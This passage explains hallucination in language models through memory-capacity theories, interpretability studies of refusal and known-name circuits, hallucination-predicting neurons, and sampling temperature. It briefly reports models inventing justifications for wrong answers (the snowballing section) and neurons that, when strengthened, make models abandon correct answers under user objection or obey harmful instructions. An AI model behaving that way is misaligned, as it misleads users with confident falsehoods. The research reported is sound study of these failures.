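Guo and Li show that the best scheme for a model with too little memory uses only two scores. Giving every claim a middling score would waste memory. They measure error with the logarithmic loss, which is the surprise at the correct verdict. Under the best scheme, every fact gets the same score, most falsehoods get 0, and a fraction q of the falsehoods get the same score as the facts. This takes log₂ (1/q) bits of memory per fact.

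For example, suppose the average loss may be at most 0.05 nats on facts and 0.03 nats on falsehoods. The best scheme gives a score of 0.951 to every fact and to about 1 per cent of falsehoods, and it uses about 6.65 bits per fact.

Giving falsehoods middling scores doesn't help the model. If some falsehoods scored 0.4 and no fact did, the model could lower that score to 0 and reduce its error without using more memory. The only falsehoods that should keep a positive score are therefore those that the memory can't separate from facts, and they must score the same as facts. A stricter cut-off can't remove these falsehoods without removing the facts too.

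The theorem doesn't determine how high the shared score will be, which depends on how much weight training gives to each kind of error. In the example with a million facts and a billion falsehoods, a claim that the filter accepts has a 1 in 11 chance of being true, so a score matching those odds would be 0.09. If training instead gives equal total weight to the facts and the falsehoods, the best score for the same claims is 0.99. Limited memory explains why a model confuses some falsehoods with facts, but its high confidence in them also depends on the training objective.

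### Tests on random strings, IDs and ISBNs

Guo and Li trained small networks, with 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Each training step used all the strings, labelled as facts, and an equal number of new random strings, labelled as false. The networks gave most false strings scores near 0, but gave a visible share of them the same high scores as the facts. The networks' scores carried about 12 per cent more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. When Guo and Li increased the weight on recognising facts, the networks accepted more falsehoods.

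In one follow-up run, the network used 1.81 bits per fact, compared with a minimum of 1.61. By the formula log₂ (1/q), that minimum corresponds to giving about a third of the false strings the same score as the facts. When facts made up 30 per cent of all possible strings, the network was further above the minimum, using 40 per cent more. The theorem assumes that facts are rare, so it applies less well to that case.

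A second set of tests used Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with two billion parameters. Guo and Li added facts to it by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's parameters fixed and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. An adapter's rank determines its size. Some adapters learned 10,000 random 13-digit IDs, and others learned 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The tests also used false ISBNs, which looked genuine because they had real prefixes and correct check digits.

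All twelve runs used between 14 and 22 per cent more information than the minimum. The excess was no smaller for the ISBNs than for the random IDs. Pretraining made the model learn faster, but it didn't noticeably reduce the memory the facts required.

No network can do better than the minimum, but trained networks come fairly close to it and make the predicted kind of error. The tests are weaker evidence of how often a chatbot will hallucinate, because the networks scored finished claims rather than writing their own. Guo and Li also calculated each minimum from the errors a network had already made, so they didn't predict its error rate from its size.

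### When a seen fact is stored too coarsely

Users more often ask a model for an answer than for a verdict on a claim. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, analyse this case. There are N questions, each with K possible answers, and chance decides which answer is right. The model sees the answers to M of the questions, keeps B bits of information about them, and then has to answer a question picked at random from all N. Its error rate has a lower bound:

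error rate ≥ (M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The second term covers the questions whose answers the model never saw. It can only guess, so it is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. The first term covers the questions whose answers it did see. B/M is the number of bits available per seen fact, and δ is the smallest error rate that any scheme can achieve with that many bits. To find δ, Wang and colleagues use a standard formula from rate-distortion theory for the number of bits needed to keep the error rate down to D:

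R(D) = log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂ (K − 1)

An exact record of one answer takes log₂ K bits. If a fraction D of the answers is allowed to be wrong, not recording which ones are wrong saves h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂ (1 − D) bits per answer. Not recording the right answers in those cases saves another D log₂ (K − 1) bits per answer.

With ten possible answers, an exact record takes 3.32 bits per fact. If the model has only 2 bits per fact, the lowest possible error rate is D = 0.193, because 3.32 − 0.71 − 0.61 = 2.00. At least 19 per cent of its answers about facts it has seen will therefore be wrong. If it saw only half of all the facts, its overall error rate is at least 55 per cent, of which about 10 points come from limited storage and 45 from guessing about the facts it didn't see.

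Getting only 19 per cent of answers wrong takes a clever code. A simpler scheme with the same 2 bits per fact would store 60 per cent of the answers exactly, guess the rest, and get 36 per cent of all answers wrong. The clever code spreads its errors across the facts by storing a single list of answers that is roughly right for many possible sets of facts.

Extra training facts can make a model less reliable on each fact while improving its overall score. Wang and colleagues calculate an example with 160 bits of memory and 5,000 questions. If the model spreads its memory evenly over 50 seen facts, it must get at least 1.1 per cent of them wrong. With 500 seen facts, it must get at least 65 per cent wrong, yet the minimum error over all 5,000 questions falls slightly, from 89.1 to 87.5 per cent. A model that could store facts selectively might keep about 48 exactly and none of the others,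 so extra facts don't have to do harm.

### Adding facts until recall fails

To test this in real models, Wang and colleagues made up names, assigned each a random digit from 0 to 9, and trained LoRA adapters on the pairs. They varied the number of facts and the rank of the adapter. Guessing would be wrong 90 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers from Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, about names that were in its training data:

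| Facts | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 2,048 | 11.8 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 8,192 | 70.4 | 38.2 | 10.5 |
| 28,672 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 71.2 |

Errors rise with the number of facts, and with larger adapters the rise starts at a higher number of facts. Three other models showed the same increase at rank 16. One of them, a DeepSeek model, got about 90 per cent of its answers wrong for names it had never seen, which is the error rate expected from guessing. Errors about seen and unseen facts therefore follow different patterns, as the bound predicts.

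With 2,048 facts, the DeepSeek model was wrong 5 per cent of the time on direct questions but 20 per cent of the time on paraphrases of them. The number of stored bits can't explain this difference, because the adapter holds the same digit however the question is worded.

Wang and colleagues also tested questions that share facts, with ten questions depending on each independent digit. Sharing facts reduced the error rate for 8,192 questions from 45 to 9 per cent, as the theory predicts. But for 28,672 questions, which depend on only 2,868 digits, the error rate was 56 per cent, higher than the 45 per cent for 8,192 unrelated digits. The theory assumes that the model already has the rules linking the questions to the digits, and learning those rules probably takes up memory too.

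An adapter's size is also a poor measure of its memory, and Wang and colleagues warn against treating the rank as the number of bits in their theorem. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured adapter capacity directly using random tokens. On a small model, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter, depending on their rank and position. Adapters on the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, stored about 1.5 times as much as equally large adapters on its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the feed-forward adapters stored more than four times as much as the attention adapters. Wang and colleagues put all their adapters on attention layers.

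Measured capacity also depends on training time. Tan and colleagues found that capacity readings were 14 to 34 per cent lower after 16,000 training steps than after 256,000. The runs on Qwen3-8B lasted 80 to 4,480 steps and included each fact only 20 times.

A rough calculation suggests that many of these adapters were not full. The 8,192 digits amount to about 27,000 bits. A rank-4 adapter in Guo and Li's tests stored about 34,000 bits, even though it had fewer trainable parameters and was used on a smaller model. A rank-4 adapter on Qwen3-8B should therefore have had room for all the digits, but it got 70 per cent of them wrong. Short training may explain much of that error. The tests show that recall fails as facts accumulate and that larger adapters help, but they don't show that the adapters were full.

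### How the two theories differ

Both theories assume random facts and a fixed amount of memory, but they count different things:

| | Guo and Li | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge whether a claim is a fact | Pick the right answer out of K |
| Facts missing from training | None | Some, which the model must guess |
| What uses memory | Recognising which claims are facts | The answers only |
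| May the model decline? | Yes, by rejecting a claim | No, in the main theorem |
| Bits per fact for no errors | Grows without limit as plausible falsehoods multiply | log₂ K |

The third row matters most for hallucination. Wang and colleagues assume that the model needs no memory to tell which questions it has seen the answers to. This assumption, which they call free addressing, lowers their bound. In Guo and Li's theory, recognising what was in the training data is what uses up the memory.

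For example, a model needs 8.51 bits to store someone's birthday exactly. If it should also decline to answer about strangers, mistaking only 1 per cent of them for people it has learned about, it needs another 6.64 bits for each person it has learned about. Without the extra bits, it can still answer correctly about everyone it has learned about, but it will also produce birthdays for strangers.

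Neither theory determines how much of a real model's memory is available for arbitrary facts. Guo and Li argue that it is far less than the parameter count suggests, because training gives priority to grammar and other regularities, which reduce the loss more. They cite an experiment with 400,000 invented profiles, in which a model with about 253 million parameters was only about 40 per cent accurate on people who appeared four times in the training text. A model with 7.2 million parameters made up almost all its answers about such people.

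Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) work out this competition mathematically in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*. They divide the information that a model keeps about its training data into three parts: general rules, arbitrary facts, and a record of which examples were in the data. When the total is fixed, keeping more information about rules or more of that record leaves less room for facts. They then trained small networks on a mixture of arbitrary facts and facts that follow from rules. When they raised the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 and kept the number of training facts the same, the networks accepted more falsehoods. Larger networks did better. The experiment did not measure the three parts directly, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

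### A storage limit is not a drive to reduce uncertainty

In the storage theories, entropy adds to what the singleton count shows. These theories give a minimum for errors about facts that a model has seen, which the count does not. They also predict that a network short of memory will give some falsehoods the same scores as facts. Guo and Li looked for that pattern and found it.

But the theories don't support the idea of a pressure against entropy. The entropy in them is a property of the facts. Ten equally likely answers carry 3.32 bits, and errors become unavoidable when the memory holds fewer. The missing bits are uncertainty that the model hasn't removed, so more memory would reduce both its uncertainty about the facts and its error rate. The entropy claim reverses this relationship by attributing falsehoods to the removal of uncertainty.

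The closest thing to a pressure in Guo and Li's experiments is the training weight on recognising facts. Raising it makes a network accept more claims, both true and false. Developers set this weight according to which errors they want to penalise, and they can lower it again without changing the size of the network.

### What retrieval and abstention can do

With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt, so the model doesn't need to store those facts in its parameters. The software still has to find the right passage, and the model has to use it correctly. When Wang and colleagues put facts into a prompt and asked about those near the middle, models made more errors as the number of facts grew.

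Abstention works within the same memory and replaces some false claims with refusals. Xu, Guo and colleagues give a formula for the exchange. If a model has R bits per fact and accepts a fraction a of the true claims, it must accept at least a fraction 2^(−(R + h(a))/a) of the false ones, where h is the same function as before. With 6.64 bits per fact, the formula gives:

| True claims the model rejects | False claims it accepts, at least |
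|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 240 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 40,000 |

Rejecting some facts therefore greatly reduces false acceptances. But when the number of plausible falsehoods is unlimited, a model with finite memory can eliminate false acceptances only by rejecting every claim.

In Wang and colleagues' theory, abstention can eliminate errors. With ten possible answers and 2 bits per fact, a model could store 60 per cent of the answers exactly and decline the other questions. If it had to answer every question about the facts it had seen, it would get at least 19 per cent wrong. Abstention eliminates errors only because free addressing identifies which answers are stored. A real network has to infer this from the question itself.

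## What happens inside a model that answers without knowing

Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside networks, have found parts of several models that help detect whether the model can answer a question. By changing those parts, they have made models invent answers or decline to answer.

A model's network is a stack of layers. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and each layer updates the list by adding to its numbers. After the last layer, the network converts the latest token's hidden state into a score for each possible next token. Some patterns in the hidden state match recognisable properties of the text, such as a mention of sport. Researchers call these patterns features, or directions. A feature can match a property without affecting what the model writes, so researchers test its effect by steering, which means strengthening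 or weakening the feature while the model runs and observing whether the reply changes.

### A circuit that declines by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, handles an unfamiliar name. When they gave it the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked the question in a chat format, it apologised and replied that it had no record of such a sports figure.

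In the chat, features for sport raised the scores of sport names, but a group of "can't answer" features raised the score of an apology by more. Features that are active in every chat switch on the "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this effect, and they also seem to be active for any name unless something suppresses them.

A question about Michael Jordan's sport activates features specific to Jordan. These features activate others for known names and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

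Steering mostly confirmed this account. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features for the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened the same features for the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make it decline the question about Jordan, and the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

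Other models don't necessarily decline by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly, declined 147 and gave false answers to 402. All the questions it declined were about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. It declined none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. In this model, the date in a question seems to trigger refusals more than a missing fact does.

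Kazei also steered Qwen3-1.7B away from refusing. Most of its refusals turned into false answers, while its correct answers stayed correct. A search for a distinct feature behind the false answers found none, which suggests the model attempts an answer by default and produces a false one when the fact is missing. Steering towards refusal could make every reply open like a refusal, but only about a third went on to decline. Kazei got the same proportion by forcing the opening words without changing the hidden state.

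The difference between the two models may come from post-training, since Claude 3.5 Haiku also guessed when continuing plain text and declined only in a chat.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found features similar to Claude's for familiar names in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

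The researchers looked for features using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large set. One direction in Gemma 2 2B responded to known names of all four types, and another to unknown names. "Michael Jordan" activated the known-name direction, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name direction. The same happened with the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and the invented title "Turquoise Submarine".

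Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name direction made the model refuse almost all of them. Removing that direction from its parameters made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders had learned these directions from the base model, before any post-training, yet the directions controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism. That mechanism also affects recall. Some attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, copy facts about a name to the position where the answer will appear. Strengthening the unknown-name direction made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was known.

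Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found a comparable direction in Qwen3-4B with a simpler method. They wrote 64 pairs of questions that differed only in whether a name was real, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about the fictional "Starlight Reverie". They averaged the hidden states for each kind of question and used the difference as the direction. Adding it in the middle layers made the model decline more often, including on questions it should have answered, and subtracting it made the model decline less often. Random directions had no effect. Directions for ambiguous questions and for harmful requests also changed how often the model declined questions about fictional names, so declining for lack of knowledge shares some of its mechanism with other refusals.

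### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

A circuit that responds to names will fail when a model has learned a name but not the fact in question. For example, when the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that other people wrote. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined to answer.

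Some of the known-name and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, although more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they partly suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers weakened the known-name and known-answer features enough, the model declined to answer instead of inventing a paper. This is one case in one model, but the test was direct, because the question stayed the same and only the strength of a few features changed.

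Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for errors of this sort on a larger scale. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may say he was born there rather than in Honolulu. The researchers call this an associated hallucination. To identify such errors, they stopped information about the subject's name from reaching the end of the question and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If it changed by more than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated. They counted other errors, such as naming a random city as an obscure person's birthplace, as unassociated.

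Llama 3 8B got 8,787 of 12,293 questions wrong, and 16 per cent of those errors were associated. The share rose from about 1 per cent for the least popular subjects to about 29 per cent for the most popular. Users probably ask about well-known subjects more often, so associated errors may be more common in practice than in the test.

Unassociated errors were easy to detect from inside the model. AUROC, a standard measure of detectors, is the chance that a detector rates a random error as more suspicious than a random correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For Llama 3 8B, detectors scored 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. Cheang and colleagues also trained models to decline the questions that led to each kind of error while still answering the ones they got right. The models learned to decline 82 per cent of the questions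 that led to unassociated errors, but only 33 per cent of those that led to associated errors.

Part of this result follows from the definition, which selects errors that depend on the subject's name as strongly as correct answers do. But associated errors also resembled correct answers in tests not used in the definition, including one that measured the effect of corrupting the name's own hidden states. Mistral 7B gave similar results.

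Models have some signals about individual facts as well as names. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) found directions that separate correct from incorrect recall before the model answers. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, a predecessor of Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature also responds to text about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. But a detector can score well overall and still miss the errors that come from strong associations, because these are a minority.

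### Abstention signals that are too weak

A model may also detect that it can't answer and answer anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested this in ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or came with a text that left out the necessary information. They calculated a margin before the model produced its first token:

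margin = top score of any token that starts an answer − top score of any token that starts an abstention

A positive margin means that the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6 per cent of cases. The margin was usually higher for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models distinguished the two kinds. Even so, it was positive for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11 per cent in a Qwen model to 41 per cent in a Gemma model.

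Each attention head and feed-forward layer adds to the hidden state, so researchers can split the margin into a contribution from each. Nguyen and colleagues found that typically about 5 per cent of these components accounted for most of the decision. Components that pushed towards answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that pushed towards abstaining tended to come later and were often too weak to turn the margin negative.

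The researchers then multiplied the output of each group by factors of up to 3. The table gives the average percentage of wrong decisions of each kind:

| Change to the model | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 32.0 |
| Strengthen components that favour abstaining | 19.7 | 41.5 |
| Strengthen components that favour answering | 41.8 | 21.0 |

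Each change reduces one kind of error and increases the other, as moving a threshold would. A separate small network that took each component's contribution as its own input did better. It was right 81.4 per cent of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than decisions based on the sign of the margin, and it wrongly declined only 12.7 per cent of answerable questions. The models therefore contain information about answerability that is lost when the contributions are added into a single score.

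The division into two groups is a simplification. Removing the components that favour answering should have made models abstain more, but it changed far more decisions from abstaining to answering (31.7 per cent) than from answering to abstaining (3.4 per cent). The study also leaves out wrong answers to questions that have a correct answer, such as a wrong birthday.

### When the right answer loses at the last layer

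For some of those questions, the right answer can be found in the model's middle layers, but the model gives a different one. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026, revised October 2026) measures how often this happens, using 500 short factual questions and eight Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

Here, a reader is a procedure that turns a middle-layer hidden state into scores for possible answers. The right answer is decodable if a reader scores its first token above the first tokens of decoys, which are answers to other questions of the same type. For a question about someone's birthplace, the decoys would be other places. The right answer is selected if its first token has the top score after the last layer.

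One of their readers applies the model's own final step to the middle layers, and another adjusts the hidden state before doing so. They also trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to pick out the right answer. As a control, they trained an identical probe with randomly chosen answers marked as right. The table covers only questions for which the model failed to select the right answer:

| Reader | Failures with a decodable right answer, range over eight models (%) |
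|---|---|
| Model's own final step | 23.2–41.8 |
| Final step with adjustment | 33.3–42.5 |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8 |
| All three of the above | 9.8–16.0 |
| Control probe | 10.0–14.9 |

The trained probe found the right answer roughly two to three times as often as the control, so its training procedure alone can't explain the result. But the readers often differed on which questions had a decodable answer. Ruscio and Thompson therefore warn against treating a decodable answer as something the model believes.

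They then raised the right answer's final score to the level typical of the model's successes. After this change, the answer's first token scored highest in 83 to 92 per cent of failures, compared with less than 1 per cent after a random change of the same size. In five Qwen3 models, the rate ranged from 47 per cent in the smallest to 85 per cent in the largest. The researchers had to know the right answer to raise its score, so these figures are less impressive than they look. The full reply was correct in only 31 to 38 per cent of cases. Decodable answers were no easier to recover than others.

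A better test of whether the model had stored the fact was to ask the same question in different prompt formats. Sometimes a model succeeded with one format and failed with another. When Ruscio and Thompson copied the hidden state from the successful run into the failed one, about two-thirds of the way through the network or later, the correct first token became the model's top prediction in 56 to 89 per cent of cases. A hidden state from a different question worked in at most 12 per cent. There were only 18 to 45 pairs of successful and failed runs per model, but they show that a model can have a fact available and fail to use it because of the wording around the question.

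The revision corrected an error in the original code, which had rescaled the final hidden state twice. This distorted the scores and affected the original conclusions. For Qwen 2.5-3B, the top token computed this way matched the model's real one only 16 per cent of the time. Ruscio and Thompson have withdrawn their division of models into those where the right answer had too little support and those where a competitor was too strong. Raising the right answer's score had seemed almost useless in Qwen 2.5-3B, but it worked for 90.7 per cent of failures in the corrected tests, which also used different prompts and a different set of failures.

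### Neurons that predict hallucination

The units inside a feed-forward layer are called neurons, and a model with a few billion parameters has hundreds of thousands of them. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched six models for neurons whose activity predicts hallucination in *H-Neurons*. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then trained a classifier to tell false answers from true ones using as few neurons as possible.

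The classifiers used fewer than one in a thousand of each model's neurons. On new trivia answers, half of them false, they correctly told true from false 70 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for the same number of random neurons. Most also worked on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that does not exist, but for Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on those questions was 43 per cent, worse than guessing.

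Gao and colleagues then changed the activity of these neurons. Increasing it generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give up a correct answer when a user objected, and obey harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. The classifiers also worked on the base models, so the neurons' link to false answers probably forms during pretraining.

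A later test found a much smaller effect on factual answers. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Between two and nine neurons out of 348,160 again predicted false answers, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.97 depending on the questions. Switching the neurons off lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, and MedGemma's accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6 to 47.7 per cent.

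If these neurons caused false answers, switching them off might be expected to raise accuracy, but accuracy fell. The study counts refusals as wrong, however, so the drop could also come from extra refusals. Gemma's accuracy was 48.2 per cent when random neurons from the same layers were switched off instead, so about one percentage point of the drop is specific to the chosen neurons.

The choice of neurons was also partly arbitrary. Cavus and colleagues used a classifier to select 22 neurons in Gemma, but 19 of them were closely correlated with neurons that were not selected. No neuron appeared in the results for all three sets of questions. These neurons are useful for detecting hallucination, but there is little evidence that it originates in them.

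### Why these faults are not a pressure against entropy

Switching off a refusal can raise the entropy of the next token. Suppose a model gives an apology a probability of 0.9 and each of ten sports a probability of 0.01. The entropy is 0.80 bits. If steering rules out the apology and leaves the other scores unchanged, each sport has a probability of 0.1 and the entropy rises to 3.32 bits, even though the model will now always name a sport it has no grounds for. These numbers are illustrative, but Kazei did find that Qwen3-1.7B gives high probabilities to the tokens of its refusals.

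Errors from strong associations fit the entropy claim better, because a strong association can produce a sharp prediction. But the link between Obama and Chicago gives a false answer about where he was born and a true one about where he taught law. Both predictions are equally sharp, so sharpness can't explain why one is false.

Entropy also can't explain why the right answer falls behind a wrong one in probability at the last layer. Suppose the right answer is Honolulu, but a model gives Chicago a probability of 0.6, Honolulu 0.3 and a third city 0.1. The entropy is 1.30 bits. Swapping the probabilities of Chicago and Honolulu would make the right answer the most likely one without changing the entropy.

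The components that favour answering are the closest thing to a real pressure on the model. They make it more likely to answer and less likely to abstain, regardless of which option has lower entropy. Researchers can measure and change this effect, and so can developers, since post-training rewards may weaken a model's tendency to abstain.

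## How choosing one word at a time turns a guess into a confident claim

Once a model has started to answer, it must produce a specific answer, even if none is clearly more probable than the rest. At each step, software called the sampler picks one token from the possibilities.

Suppose a model states the birthday of someone who never appeared in its training text, writing the month first. It gives each month a probability of about 1/12, and the sampler draws "July". At the next step only the days of July are likely, and the sampler draws "3". If the sampler had drawn "March" first, the model would have completed a March date just as fluently.

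*Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs* (Johnson, Huo and Li, 2026) describes this loop as feedback, because each drawn token becomes part of the input for the next step. The input doesn't record how probable each token was, so the network receives the same "July" whether the sampler drew it at a probability of 1/12 or the user copied it from a birth certificate.

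### Why the sentence looks certain

An unknown birthday carries 8.51 bits of entropy, 3.58 from the choice of month and 4.93 from the choice of day. Suppose the month and day are two tokens in a 20-token sentence, and the other 18, such as the name and "was born on", are almost certain. The average is then 8.51 / 20, or about 0.43 bits per token, which is about the same entropy as a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.91 and 0.09. The sentence looks nearly certain by this average, although its date is a 1-in-365 guess. In a 100-token paragraph with no other uncertainty, the average would be 0.09 bits.

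A true sentence can have the same average entropy. If a model has learned the date but faces eight or nine even choices between two equally good wordings, the sentence's entropy also totals about 8.5 bits. The average doesn't show whether the model was uncertain about the wording or the fact. Entropies for single tokens are more informative, because they are high at the month and day when the model is guessing the date, but a reader sees neither these nor the average.

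### What each method of choosing removes

Greedy choice is the setting that always takes the top-scoring token. Operators usually select it by setting the temperature to zero.

At any temperature above zero, even tokens that make no sense in context have some chance of being chosen. If they share 0.1 per cent of the probability at each step, a 200-token reply has an 18 per cent chance of including at least one. Truncation samplers remove unlikely tokens before one is chosen. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) compares several. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling (also called top-p) keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps more tokens when the probabilities are spread out. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's.

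For the customer-service assistant at a temperature of 1, nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 keeps three actions and removes the denial, which had a probability of 0.019. For the unknown birthday, it removes almost nothing:

| Method | What it removes | Months left | Days of July left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | All but the top-scoring token | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature 1 alone | Nothing | 12 | 31 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | All but the 40 most probable tokens | 12 | 31 |
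| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | Tokens outside the smallest set holding 95 per cent of the probability | 12 | 30 |
| Min-p, 0.05 | Tokens less than a twentieth as probable as the top one | 12 | 31 |

The truncation samplers remove nonsense but keep nearly all the wrong dates, because these are as probable as the right one. Greedy decoding picks a single date, which is almost certainly wrong, and outputs it every time someone asks the same question.

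What the model has learned determines which method makes fewer errors. The next table gives the percentage chance of a wrong answer in three invented cases. In the first two, the model has three candidate answers, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1.

| What the model has learned | Temperature 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer has a probability of 0.6 | 0 | 22 | 40 | 53 |
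| The right answer has a probability of 0.3 | 100 | 80 | 70 | 67 |
| All 365 dates are equally probable | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

Temperature zero makes answers repeatable in all three cases, because the same scores always lead to the same token, but it makes them true only in the first case. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) similarly explains to industrial users that a lower temperature can reduce variation between runs but can't prevent hallucinations caused by missing, outdated or incorrect information in the parameters.

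### Temperature and accuracy in real models

*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports that accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, and that some small models lost over 60 per cent of their accuracy. But the test used only questions the models had already answered correctly. These questions resemble the first row of the table, where a higher temperature can only lower accuracy.

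The effect almost disappears on questions that the models had not already answered correctly. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four open models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts at temperatures of 0 and 1. The share of complete answers differed by at most 0.46 percentage points between the two temperatures. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, scored 15.8 per cent at 0 and 16.0 per cent at 1.

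Higher temperatures can sharply reduce accuracy, but mostly by making the text incoherent. La Rosa tested thirteen open models on school maths problems and ten-option multiple-choice questions. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 points on the multiple-choice questions. The loss came mainly from replies that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, while the share of completed wrong answers did not rise. Truncation sampling restored accuracy to within six points of its level at 0.7. For models that held their accuracy, no truncation sampler improved on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0, which is roughly the range most services use. These were reasoning tasks, so the result may not apply to recalling facts.

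In the largest study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), Roig, of Kamiwaza AI, tested 35 open models on questions about supplied documents at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Some questions were about people or things that the documents never mention, so any specific answer was a fabrication. Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60 per cent of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, but a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53 per cent.

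Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. The figures don't support this, because Roig compared a single zero setting with three higher ones. If temperature made no difference, one of the three higher settings would still come out best about 75 per cent of the time. The differences were also small, with overall accuracy typically varying by about two points between temperatures, compared with 72 points between the best and worst models.

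Roig's evidence that temperature zero causes endless repetition is stronger. With documents of about 128,000 tokens, 14 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's replies at temperature zero ran on until the software cut them off, compared with 2 per cent at a temperature of 1. Once a phrase has appeared several times, it can become the most probable continuation, and a model that always picks the most probable word then keeps repeating it. Johnson and colleagues found similar loops in models without post-training, and they compare the way models escape these loops at higher temperatures to a change in a physical system.

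### When an early error produces later ones

A drawn token can also make later falsehoods more likely. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested this with ChatGPT and GPT-4, both now old models. It used 500 yes-or-no questions of each of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. In theory, a model can't reliably answer the harder questions about primes and flights in the single step that produces its first token. Yet the first token was "Yes" or "No" in over 95 per cent of replies.

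GPT-4 got 83 per cent of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60 per cent, and both gave a justification for every wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 replied that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685. The researchers checked each false justification in a new conversation, for instance by asking whether 13 divides the number. GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent of its false justifications as wrong and ChatGPT 67 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call it snowballing when a model gives a wrong answer and then supports it with claims that it can reject when asked about them separately.

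They attribute snowballing to the difference between training and use. In training, the model continues text from its training documents, but in use it continues its own output, including any errors.

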